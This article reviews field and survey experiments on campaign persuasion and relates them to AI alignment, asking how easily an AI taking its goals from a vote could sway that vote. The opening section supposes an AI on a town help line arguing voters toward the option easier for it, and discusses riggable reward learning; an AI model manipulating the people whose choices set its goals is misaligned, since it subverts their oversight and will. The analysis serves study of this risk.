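# How Easily Votes Can Be Steered: Campaign Experiments, Swing Voters and AI Persuasion

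## What it means to steer a vote

Political persuasion is the attempt to change which candidate or proposal people support. Social scientists have measured it in election campaigns since 1940, first by interviewing the same voters month after month and later by running randomized trials within campaigns. Most of this research concerns the United States. This research also bears on a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. The question is how easily an AI that takes its goals from a vote could change that vote.

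Suppose a town of 1,000 voters holds a referendum on whether to build a new reservoir or patch the old one, and tells an AI system to carry out whichever project wins. Patching is much easier. The system also runs the town's help line, so it talks to voters every day. If it argues for patching on the help line and patching wins, it can then do exactly what the vote told it to do. If the mayor made the decision instead, the system would have to persuade only one person. Whether the vote is harder to steer than the mayor depends largely on quantities that campaign researchers have already measured.

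The *principal* is the person or body whose wishes an AI is meant to serve, in this case the town. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for the people whose instructions the model should weigh and for whom it should act. A *value source* is whatever the AI takes its goals from, here the referendum result. *Steerability* is how much a deliberate influencer can change the chance of getting the decision it wants. An AI can follow the referendum result exactly and still fail to serve the town if it influenced the voters who produced that result.

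Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when a system that learns its goal from people can gain by interfering with the lesson. Their running example is a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask, and a child out for reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. Seen from the start, with $P(R \mid \pi)$ for the probability of ending up with goal $R$ under behaviour $\pi$, a process is unriggable only if the average goal

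$$\sum_R P(R \mid \pi)\,R$$

is the same for every $\pi$. If the child knows that its parents agree, but not on which career, asking either one just reveals a fact about the world, and the process is *uninfluenceable*. The referendum becomes riggable as soon as the help line can shift the odds of either result. Steerability is the size of that shift.

One current proposal is to use votes as a source of values for AI. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes AI agents whose actions depend on people's votes. It requires that a vote for something make that thing more likely, since otherwise the vote would not express anyone's will. This link between votes and outcomes could also give an agent an incentive to influence how people vote. Under the definition that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adopts, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so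 raises its reward in training, and a system that can influence people easily will often have one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists political campaigning among the occupations that already depend on influencing people. It argues that most AI systems deployed with humans will change human preferences whether their makers want this or not.

### Counting the votes that move

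How much the help line could accomplish comes down to a piece of accounting:

$$\text{change in margin} = 2 \times N \times r \times p \times s - b$$

Here $N$ is the number of voters and $r$ is *reach*, the share of them who receive a persuasive message. The *persuasion effect*, $p$, is the change in support that the message causes among those who receive it. Researchers measure it in percentage points, so a rise from 48% to 50% is two points. The share of the effect that lasts until voting day is $s$, and $b$ is the net number of votes that opponents win back by responding. The outcome flips when the change exceeds the *margin*, the number of votes by which the influencer's side would otherwise lose.

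The 2 is there because a *conversion*, one voter moving from one side to the other, takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. Someone who would have stayed at home and now votes adds only one net vote. This doubling is easy to count twice, because some studies score a vote for the opponent as −1 and a vote for the favoured candidate as +1, so their effects already include it. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, an analysis of 49 field experiments, rescored such studies to 0 and 1 so that every effect measured a change in vote share.

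Suppose the reservoir leads in the town by 520 votes to 480, a margin of 40. The help line reaches half the voters, 500 people, and raises support for patching among them by 4 points, which makes 20 conversions. Half of these people drift back before voting day. The remaining 10 conversions cut the margin by 20, because each takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. The reservoir's supporters notice the campaign and raise the margin again by 4. The reservoir still wins, 512 to 488. Had the town been split 507 to 493, the same campaign would have made patching win, 501 to 499.

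The factors multiply, so one weak factor limits the total effect. Reaching the entire town would bring the change to 36 net votes, still short of 40. Reaching the entire town with a message twice as persuasive would bring it to 76. A superb argument changes no votes if it reaches nobody, or if it reaches a vast audience that forgets it by voting day.

Steerability is how much a push changes an option's chance of winning, so it depends on the likely margin, which nobody knows beforehand, as well as on the net votes gained. If patching's final lead without any interference is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and +100 votes, a push worth 16 net votes raises patching's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. If the possible leads run only from −20 to +20, the same push raises the chance to 90%. The effect is larger in the second case because the contest is closer, not because the voters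 are more gullible.

### How researchers measure the effect

The persuasion effect is the hardest of these numbers to measure by observation alone, since people who hear a campaign's message differ in many ways from people who don't. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives the message. Those who don't receive it form the *control group*, and if support differs between the groups by more than chance would produce, the message must have caused the difference. A *field experiment* is a randomized trial conducted on real voters through a real campaign. In a *survey experiment*, recruited participants see a message and answer questions immediately afterwards.

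Survey experiments are cheaper, but they measure $p$ soon after people see the message and leave $s$ unknown. Kalla and Broockman note that researchers usually run them away from a live campaign and often ask about issues, on which opinions seem to behave differently from choices between candidates. A large effect in a survey experiment is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a campaign would achieve than to a forecast of it.

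A particular difficulty in field experiments is that many of the voters a campaign tries to contact never come to the door. In Kalla and Broockman's canvassing trials, voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions, so that they would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then called on all of them with either the campaign's message or a placebo script on another subject. The two scripts were identical until the voter came to the door. Among people who answered the door, the researchers compared those assigned the campaign's message with those assigned the placebo. This separates the effect of a conversation ($p$ in the formula) from how many conversations a campaign can get ($r$).

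Every estimate from a trial is partly due to chance. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. The range can be very wide. In one study that Kalla and Broockman collected, candidates knocked on doors themselves, and the estimated effect was 20.7 points with an interval from 0.3 to 41.1, which is compatible with almost no effect or with one large enough to produce a landslide. A *meta-analysis* averages many trials, giving more weight to the precise ones, and can reveal a pattern that no single trial could establish.

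### Minimal effects, rejected and reopened

The first serious attempt to watch voters make up their minds was a survey without randomization, which Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. In May 1940, interviewers for a team led by Lazarsfeld, a sociologist, called at every fourth house in Erie County, Ohio. From some 3,000 people, the team drew a panel of 600 and interviewed them every month until just after the presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. The team reinterviewed three other groups of 600 only once each, and comparing them with the panel showed that repeated questioning had not noticeably changed the panel's behaviour.

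About half the voters had already chosen in May. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, another 28% decided late, 15% became undecided and then returned to their first choice, and only 8% switched sides. Wealth, religion and living in town or country predicted most votes, including many votes of people who had not yet decided. The few who switched had paid very little attention to political media, as Mutz (2012) stresses in *The Great Divide*, so it is hard to credit the campaign with converting them.

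This was the origin of the *minimal effects* thesis, the claim that campaigns change few people's vote choices. Joseph Klapper, a researcher at Columbia University, stated it in general form. His paper *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957) reported that reinforcement of an existing choice had been about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a 1948 study of Elmira, New York. He explained this by a "protective net" around each person. People seek out messages they agree with, remember them better, and belong to groups that hold them to their views. Klapper's 1960 book made the thesis standard, though he had never claimed that media were powerless. He expected direct effects wherever the net was missing, which matters for a referendum on reservoirs, where voters have no party label to guide them.

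The 8% includes switches in both directions and from any cause, so it doesn't measure the campaign's effect, although it is often read that way. Erie County also had no comparison group of voters whom the campaign hadn't reached. The true persuasion effect could have been smaller, or larger if some movements cancelled each other out.

Later scholars made roughly these criticisms. Iyengar and Simon, in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, argued that the surveys relied on people's unreliable reports of what they had seen. In one set of experiments, more than half the participants could not recall an advertisement about thirty minutes after watching it. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, reanalysed a panel of 758 people from the 1980 presidential campaign and estimated that random noise made up about a quarter of the variation in their answers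 about media use. After he corrected for the noise, the estimated effect of television news on opinions of the candidates was roughly 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, in some cases about twice the uncorrected figure. He did not attribute every null finding to bad measurement, however. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) added that the early results may not apply today because they came from a society organised around parties, churches and unions, which have since weakened.

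Mutz was not persuaded by the complaint about measurement. She replied that reports of media use are at least as reliable as the opinions researchers try to predict with them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because random error in measuring media use tends to shrink its estimated effect, while random error in measuring opinions only makes the estimate less precise. Her better argument is that surveys with equally poor measures do detect people learning facts from the media, so they should also detect persuasion if there were much of it.

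The political scientist John Zaller raised the objection that was hardest to answer. According to Mutz, he argued that both sides persuade enormous numbers of people, but their effects roughly cancel out, so the campaign seems to have no effect. If one side stopped campaigning, he held, the other would win by a landslide. Surveys of voters exposed to heavy campaigning from both sides can't easily rule this out.

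Randomizing individual voters helps with this problem. Kalla and Broockman observe that an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the control group cannot target replies only at the voters who were contacted, so those replies cannot hide the effect of the contact being tested. Their average effect for general elections was still about zero, which made the old thesis plausible again. A trial like this measures the effect of one more contact on top of everything else voters hear. It doesn't show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning, or how opponents would respond to a campaign large enough to notice, so $b$ remains mostly guesswork. But the effect of one more contact is the right starting point for an influencer joining a contest already under way.

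All of this evidence concerns changing minds. The accounting takes the ballot, the list of eligible voters and an honest count as given, and Kalla and Broockman say that their trials don't measure the effects of a candidate's positions or overall message. Iyengar and Simon describe how control of the agenda can work without changing anyone's view on any issue. When news of the American hostages in Iran displaced other subjects at the end of the 1980 campaign, voters judged Jimmy Carter on terrorism, which hurt him. The formula also leaves out fraud, changes to who may vote, and the child with two parents, who picks which one to ask without changing either's mind. An AI that could decide who gets a ballot, or what question is on it, might steer the town's referendum even if it couldn't persuade anyone.

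## What field experiments on campaign contact found

When a Republican runs against a Democrat, campaign contact in the last two months before election day changes almost nobody's vote. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is one voter in 800. Their average is about one in 30 for ballot measures, such as the town's reservoir referendum, where voters decide directly on a law or a tax and the options carry no party label. Both figures average experiments of very uneven quality, and the figure for party contests depends on fewer studies than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

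### Averaging the older trials

Kalla and Broockman started with a list of experiments from an earlier article on methods, circulated it on several academic mailing lists, and wrote to most of the studies' authors to ask what was missing. They included studies of mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertising in US elections at every level of government. Most were randomized trials, but some were *quasi-experiments*, which don't assign contact at random but try to approximate random assignment, for example by comparing how opinions changed over the same weeks among voters who did and didn't get a visit. The search found 40 studies, plus at least five with null results that nobody had written up, so the public record probably overrepresents successes.

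Two of their rules affect how to read the averages. They used each study's effect on everyone the campaign had chosen to contact, and ignored subgroups that researchers had picked out after seeing the results. Wherever they could, they also estimated the effect on people who actually received the message. That estimate corresponds to $p$ in the previous section's accounting and leaves out reach.

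| Setting | Number of estimates | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General elections, contact in the last two months | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured at once | 11 | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured later | 4 | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 7 | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 23 | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

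The "1 in 800" figure is another way of writing 0.13 points, or 0.13 extra votes for every 100 people contacted. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate is 1 in 175, roughly the top of the interval. A campaign that reached everyone in a town of 1,000 in a general election would convert one or two people by the best estimate and five or six by the most optimistic one.

A mail experiment that Alan Gerber reported in 2004 supplies most of the precision in the table's top row. A meta-analysis weights each estimate by roughly $1/\text{SE}^2$, where SE is the *standard error*, the typical size of the estimate's chance error. (A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side.) Applying these weights to the 29 published intervals reproduces the average of 0.13 points and gives Gerber's experiment about 72% of the total weight. The experiment's effect was 0.01 points, with an interval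 from −0.48 to 0.50. Without it, the average rises to about 0.4 points and the interval widens to between −0.4 and 1.2. The average is still small and compatible with zero, but the limit of 1 in 175 is mostly a finding about mail, and it would be a mistake to apply it to conversations.

Kalla and Broockman call the effects of early contact and of contact in primaries clear, but both confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The average effect of early contact is 2.13 points with every study included. It rises to 3.16, with an interval from 1.34 to 4.99, without a single study of seven kinds of advertising that they treat as an exception. Dropping a study because it disagrees with the rest is hard to justify, so 2.13 is the safer figure. In primaries, where candidates of the same party compete for its nomination, the estimates range from 0.4 points for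 automated phone calls to 42.3 for a county commission candidate who knocked on doors herself. Three of the seven estimates are individually distinguishable from zero. Campaigns can almost certainly persuade people in primaries, but the average of 4.51 points is a poor guide to how many.

Ballot measures give the firmest positive result, although the 23 estimates come from only five studies. Twelve come from one mail experiment, in which Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton randomly assigned whole precincts and recorded the vote on twelve measures. The effects ranged from −0.25 to 2.8 percentage points and averaged about 1.9. Personal contact seems to have had larger effects. In Laura Keane and David Nickerson's study, phone calls and visits moved the vote on five measures by 3.0 to 6.3 points, and a 2011 canvass in Ohio about collective bargaining moved votes by 6.5 points. Mail has roughly no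 effect late in a general election, but it changed about two votes per hundred on these questions, which had no party label. The 4-point effect in the reservoir example was well within the range of these results.

### Nine studies at the door

Research on turnout suggests that conversations are the form of contact most likely to persuade, but the older trials measured their effects poorly. Eight studies of personal contact close to election day found an average effect of −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The negative estimate would mean that canvassers drove voters away, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

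The most extreme of these results shows where the noise came from. Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny studied a canvass in two Pennsylvania legislative districts, where voters assigned a visit were 6 points less likely than the control group to support the endorsed candidate. Most of those voters never spoke to a canvasser, so the effect on the people reached has to be larger:

$$\text{effect on those reached} = \frac{\text{difference between the assigned groups}}{\text{share of the assigned group reached}}$$

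The campaign had recorded a contact rate of about 10%, which the original researchers thought was too low. Kalla and Broockman assumed 20% instead. Dividing by that rate gave an effect of −30 points, with an interval from −60 to just above zero. Dividing by the recorded rate would have given −60 points. The division multiplies the chance error by the same factor as the effect.

The placebo design described in the previous section avoids this division because it compares only people who opened the door. Kalla and Broockman used it in seven of nine new studies in 2015 and 2016, and used quasi-experiments in the other two. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* describes their partner, Working America, as the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO, a major federation of American labour unions. A canvasser asked the voter which issue was most urgent for their family and which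 candidate they preferred. The canvasser then presented Working America as independent of any party and explained the candidates' records on that issue. Everyone in a household got the same script, either persuasive or placebo.

Afterwards, Working America invited everyone who had opened the door to take follow-up surveys and paid them with gift cards. The surveys asked how people would vote, how much they liked each candidate and sometimes who was better qualified, and Kalla and Broockman combined the answers into one index. They measured effects on the index in *standard deviations*, a unit of how widely answers spread. They then halved the effects to approximate percentage points, because a vote scored 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 in an evenly split race. The "points" in these studies therefore reflect both how much people liked a candidate and how they meant to vote.

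In Philadelphia, canvassers visited voters six weeks before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. A week later, support for the endorsed candidate was about 11 points higher among voters they had tried to persuade than in the placebo group. In the last week of the campaign the gap was still 9 points, but the estimate was so noisy that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. In a special election for Washington's state legislature that September, visits initially raised support by 6 points. After the election, the estimated effect was about 2 points, with a standard error of more than 3.

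The clearest case of an effect disappearing came from the 2016 Senate race in Ohio. Visits in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic candidate by 6 points, but when the researchers surveyed the same voters around election day, the effect was −0.2 points. The same conversations also covered the presidential race, where they had no detectable effect even at first. An earlier round of Ohio visits, around the start of June, had no detectable effect on the Senate race, although this was when voters had heard least. That estimate was 0.5 points with a standard error of 3, which is too noisy to be strong evidence against the idea that early contact works. Still, only one of the two early attempts in Ohio had a detectable effect.

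Trials held near the election in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri produced a pooled effect of about −0.25 percentage points (interval roughly −2.2 to 1.7). Kalla and Broockman added the older studies of personal contact and two quasi-experiments aimed at voters whom the earlier trials had identified as persuadable, and estimated an effect of 0.58 points (interval −0.50 to 1.66). This is a better figure for conversations than 0.13. At the top of its interval, one in every 60 people spoken to would be converted, almost three times the rate of 1 in 175.

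### Early persuasion fades

Four studies measured an early effect and then looked for it again nearer the vote. In three of them, researchers also tried the same kind of contact late in the campaign. Kalla and Broockman assembled the results, here in percentage points:

| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
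| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, race for governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington legislative race | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The television effect disappeared within a week. David Doherty and Scott Adler, who ran the mail experiment, sent their leaflets in mid-August and surveyed the voters again about nine weeks later, so nobody knows how quickly that effect faded. The later measurements are imprecise, with standard errors between 1.4 and 3.4 points. In Washington, the fall from 5.8 to 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. Some decay is hard to doubt because all four effects fell, but the evidence that they fell to zero is weaker.

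This pattern makes it hard for a general-election campaign to time its contact with voters. The effect of contact in the summer has time to wear off, so $s$ is small, but by October $p$ has already shrunk. There is much less evidence on timing for primaries and ballot measures, because researchers ran nearly all of those experiments close to the vote. The ballot-measure average of 3.23 points therefore describes opinions at about the time people voted, but doesn't show how long such an effect would have lasted. Philadelphia's 9-point effect after five weeks is the main hint that persuasion lasts longer without party labels.

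### Party labels and what voters already know

Kalla and Broockman explain the difference between settings by noting that a message can change a vote either by giving the voter a new reason or by making a reason the voter already has seem more important for a while.

Campaigns run out of new reasons first, because by late October news coverage has exposed voters to most of what a campaign could tell them. A voter who has heard a fact for weeks without remembering it is unlikely to remember it from a leaflet. New facts can also sway fewer people than they once could, because Americans' opinions on issues have come to line up with their party. Few voters are now *cross-pressured*, meaning that they agree with the other party about something they care about. For everyone else, learning a candidate's position mostly gives them another reason to vote as they would have anyway.

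Emphasis has a limited effect for a different reason. Once both sides are campaigning, voters hear the competing considerations together, so one more reminder of either side's case adds little. Most people then vote by the party label on the ballot. In the summer there is less coverage and competition, so a message can make one consideration stand out until voters hear the others from the rest of the campaign. This would explain both the early effect and its decay. Ballot measures have no party labels, so both new reasons and emphasis are more likely to change votes.

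North Carolina provided a small test of this within a single visit. In 2016, Working America's canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left a flyer endorsing candidates for governor and for the state Supreme Court. The court race was nonpartisan, so its candidates had no party label. On the same approximate scale, the flyer raised support for the endorsed court candidate by about 9 points and for the Democrat running for governor by about 3.5. The conversations moved the Senate race by about 2 points and the presidential race by about −1. The difference between the flyer's effects in the two races is small enough to be chance, and Kalla and Broockman point out that people answering the survey at home may have had the flyer in view.

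If party labels protect voters from persuasion, people without a party should be easier to persuade. Kalla and Broockman also tested this. Among voters who leaned towards neither party, canvassing had an average effect of 4.3 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 14.0. When they included independents who leaned towards a party, the average effect was −0.1 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 5.0. There were too few of these voters to show whether they are easier to persuade.

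General elections and ballot measures also differ in two ways that could explain the difference in results. Ballot measures lack party labels, and many get less coverage than a presidential race, so voters know less about them. Kalla and Broockman argue that competition alone can't explain the difference, since nearly all the primaries and ballot measures in their data were close contests, but that doesn't show how much is due to the missing labels and how much to voters' lack of knowledge.

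The 2020 presidential election made it possible to separate the effect of party loyalty from that of prior knowledge, because both candidates had a party label but voters knew far more about Donald Trump, the incumbent, than about Joe Biden. The two researchers wrote more than 400 messages and compared their effects. Messages about Biden had much larger effects than messages about Trump, whereas both would have had little effect if party loyalty made voters impervious to evidence. Voters accepted what they learned about Trump and rated him worse on the subject of the message, but their overall opinion of him barely changed because they already knew so much else about him. Specific, factual messages worked better than the vague attacks that real campaigns favour. Much of the movement came from partisans shifting towards the other party's candidate.

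These results support one part of the 2018 explanation and weaken another. What voters already know seems to limit persuasion even when the party label is the same for every message. The label may matter largely because it is a very informative piece of knowledge that every voter has. One pair of candidates is a narrow basis for a general rule, and Trump and Biden differed in more than familiarity. But if the rule holds, voters are not easy to persuade on a ballot measure just because it has no party label. Voters who had argued about their town's reservoir for ten years would be harder to persuade than voters who had first heard of it last month.

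### Saturation, one partner and single contacts

An average effect of about zero could still mislead in several ways. Randomizing individual voters accounts for responses from rival campaigns, but not for *saturation*. A trial of the hundredth leaflet could find no effect even if the first 99 together had a large one.

Kalla and Broockman have two answers to this. First, contact worked in primaries and ballot measures that were also hard fought. Second, few voters in 2016 had met another canvasser, so they could hardly have had many such conversations already. The second answer relies on an election-day survey of 5,446 people, in which 24% of those Working America hadn't visited recalled some in-person contact from a campaign, while 92% recalled television advertising.

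That survey is weaker support than it looks. Kalla and Broockman report that only 38% of the 718 people Working America had visited recalled any in-person contact. If most people forget a visit, the true share who had met another canvasser could be much higher than 24%. The television figure is also a problem, because voters who have seen an argument many times on television have already heard it, even if no canvasser has made it to them. The comparison with primaries and ballot measures is the better answer, though if voters there knew less to begin with, they were also less saturated.

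Working America, the only partner in the new studies, does not seem to have been simply bad at persuasion. Its effect on vote choice in the Philadelphia primary, where the candidates shared a party, was more than twice the average for other primaries. Its canvassers also raised turnout by nearly 2 points in a separate 2016 trial in North Carolina, which Kalla and Broockman calculate is 43% more than expected from earlier research. The evidence is still limited in range, since most of the new evidence comes from a single election year and from canvassers supporting Democrats, and most of the older experiments also involved Democratic or liberal groups.

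Kalla and Broockman concede that single contacts could have effects too small for their trials to detect, and that many such effects could add up to enough votes to matter. They suggest that a party could settle the question by randomly choosing which districts get a whole campaign strategy.

A more recent experiment comes closer to measuring repeated exposure. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some participants could earn $20 every two weeks, up to nine times, by answering quiz questions about the creators' posts. People who took the quizzes watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group did. Participants assigned to mainly political creators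 became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris, which Chmel and colleagues consider larger than the usual effect of campaign contact.

A doorstep visit is a single contact, whereas 11 to 15 videos from each of five creators add up to 55 to 75 extra videos over five months. If their total effect were 4 points, each video would contribute about 0.06 of a point, less than half of Kalla and Broockman's 0.13 and far too little for any of their trials to detect. The two findings are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that measuring the effect of one message may be the wrong way to judge sustained influence.

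The 2024 result has limitations. The votes were self-reported, and the shift was clearest in comparison with people paid to follow non-political creators. That comparison group had drifted to the right, which accounts for part of the gap. The groups' party preferences had also moved closer together again by January, and nothing the researchers tried raised turnout. Still, the experiment took place during a presidential campaign, amid party labels and competing messages. Creators who rarely discussed politics seem to have had more influence per political video than those who discussed it constantly, and followers rated them as more trustworthy. Studies of one-time visits by strangers could easily miss such an effect.

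Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, are more skeptical. They argue that research isolating one element of a campaign from everything else going on probably overstates that element's effect, and that sizable persuasive effects are very unlikely in real elections. The field trials support their view for single contacts near a US general election. The 2024 experiment, conducted after they wrote, is the best reason so far to doubt that the same holds for months of exposure to someone a voter has come to trust.

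### A different result from France

Almost all of this evidence is American, and the largest foreign experiment had a different result. Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, randomized precincts during François Hollande's 2012 French presidential campaign, in which Socialist canvassers knocked on five million doors. The campaign was large enough for him to measure the effect in official vote counts instead of survey answers.

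*The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary of the study by the research network J-PAL, reports that canvassing raised Hollande's vote share by 3.24 points in the first round and 2.75 in the second. These gains came mainly from right-wing candidates, and because canvassing didn't change turnout, they were conversions or something close to them. Pons estimated that the visits accounted for a quarter of Hollande's winning margin. Based on Kalla and Broockman's average, one would expect almost no effect in an American general election.

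The French estimates cover only the 791 of 3,260 territories where canvassers followed the random list of precincts. Across all 3,260, J-PAL reports no significant effect on any outcome. The visits may still have worked. Where canvassers ignored the list, precincts assigned to be visited and those assigned for comparison may have received much the same treatment, which would dilute any effect. If visits had a true effect of 3 points in a quarter of the territories, and the assignment had no bearing on which precincts were visited elsewhere, the national comparison would show less than 1 point. But the territories that followed the list were probably better organized, and a weaker operation might have persuaded fewer people.

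The effect also lasted longer than the American ones, though it faded more than J-PAL's description of it as largely persistent suggests. In the first round of the parliamentary elections a month later, Socialist candidates gained an extra 0.94 points in the same precincts, under a third of Hollande's gain. In the European elections two years later, the gain was 0.37 points. These elections had different candidates, so part of the drop may be because people liked Hollande more without liking his party more. Still, even a small effect after two years is hard to reconcile with effects that vanish within weeks.

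French voters also had party labels and a presidential campaign that dominated the news, so labels and coverage can't be enough by themselves to stop persuasion. Canvassing had been rare in France, and the law there requires broadcasters to give candidates equal coverage, so a visit may have given voters more new information than it would in Ohio. J-PAL's summary attributes the gains to changed beliefs about Hollande's quality as a candidate, while voters' policy preferences stayed the same. This fits the finding from 2020 that people change their minds when they learn something new about a person they don't yet know well. Novelty can't be the whole explanation, though, because a visit from Working America was also a first for many of the voters it failed to persuade.

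## Why small advertising effects can still win votes

A campaign can show an advertisement millions of times, so even a tiny effect per showing can produce thousands of votes. Suppose each *impression*, meaning one showing of an advertisement to one person, raises support for a candidate by 0.015 percentage points. That is about one conversion for every 6,700 impressions. In a state where 5 million people vote, a candidate who shows each voter ten more advertisements than the opponent does would make 7,500 conversions. Each conversion adds a vote for the candidate and takes one from the opponent, so the candidate would gain 15,000 net votes. At 6 cents per impression, the extra advertisements would cost $3 million, or $200 per net vote. Researchers have inferred similar figures for real Senate campaigns.

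No ordinary experiment could detect the effect of one such impression. If researchers showed the advertisement once to a random half of participants and recorded everyone's vote, they would need about 350 million voters, roughly the population of the United States, for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.015-point effect. Researchers therefore either survey people right after they watch an advertisement, when the effect is likely to be largest, or look in election returns for the combined effect of thousands of broadcasts.

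Margins tend to grow with the electorate, so a large electorate doesn't by itself make a vote easier to steer. Ten extra impressions per voter change the margin by 0.3% of the votes cast, whatever the size of the electorate, and an effect this small can decide only contests that are already close. It amounts to 15,000 votes in the state but only 3 in the town of 1,000 that is voting on its reservoir. Patching trails there by 40 votes, so its supporters would have to show every voter about 137 advertisements to win.

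### One more advertisement in 2016

In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) repeated the same survey experiment throughout the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the survey company YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch a campaign advertisement (two in most weeks) or a placebo advertisement for car insurance before they took a short survey. The study covered 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

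On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a 1-to-5 scale, and moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Only the change in ratings was statistically distinguishable from zero; the interval for vote intentions ran from about −0.7 to 2.1 points.

Coppock and colleagues found little support for the popular explanation that small average effects hide large effects on the right audience, or large effects in opposite directions. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and advertisements from outside groups about as well as those from the candidates. Independents moved no more than partisans. Democrats did respond better to advertisements for their own side (0.106 points on the rating scale) than to those for the other side (−0.026), but Republicans showed no such pattern.

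Their results also show how published research could exaggerate these differences. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on ratings, readers would have seen one large negative effect in May, and one large positive and two negative effects in October. Theorists might then have tried to explain why advertising backfires in spring. Across all 59 comparisons, the differences look mostly like chance.

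The claim that effects hardly vary is weaker for votes than the paper's title suggests. The true effects on vote intention had an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, nearly three times the average effect. If all the advertisements had worked equally well, chance would have produced variation as large as the researchers observed about 7 times in 100. The experiments rule out enormous effects, but they can't show whether one advertisement is twice as effective as another.

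People in battleground states, where both campaigns advertise heavily, changed their ratings about as much as people elsewhere. Coppock and colleagues take this as a hint that heavy advertising doesn't weaken the effect of further ads. But the effect on vote intentions was 1.7 points lower in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0. A lower effect would be expected if voters there were saturated with ads, so the question remains open.

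### What campaigns' own tests found

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger collection of experiments to measure the differences between advertisements more precisely. It analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements online. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements and about 500,000 respondents. Swayable handed over every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, whatever its result.

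Each respondent watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service video, such as one about smoking, and then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The averages below are therefore changes in stated likelihood, which only approximate changes in vote share.

| Advertisements | Average effect (points) | 95% interval | Standard deviation of true effects |
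|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, offices below president | 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 |

The original article gave the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct to 1.4. The last column describes real differences between advertisements, after the researchers removed the variation that chance alone would produce. Roughly,

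$$\text{variance of the estimates} = \text{variance of the true effects} + \text{variance from chance}$$

and the size of each experiment determines the chance part.

Effects were smallest in the presidential race, where voters knew the candidates best. This fits the earlier evidence that existing knowledge limits persuasion. The 2018 average is less reliable than the others because some of those experiments concerned primaries, and because people who had seen the placebo were more likely to skip the questions about candidates or choose "no opinion".

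Both research teams call the effects small, but Hewitt and colleagues emphasise that the differences between advertisements matter to a campaign. The effects of the 2020 presidential advertisements had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so few differed from the average by more than 0.6. Yet an advertisement 0.3 points above an average of 0.8 converts over a third more people for the same money. The standard deviation was 0.51 of the average effect across all three groups, and nearer 0.4 in the 2020 groups alone.

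### Why testing beats theory

A campaign could exploit these differences cheaply if it knew in advance what makes an advertisement persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement for tone, speaker, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features that scholars or campaign professionals consider important. In only one of 39 tests did a feature predict success consistently across elections. The exception was in 2020, when "pushier" advertisements improved ratings of the candidate more in both the presidential race and down-ballot races, but they weren't consistently better at winning votes.

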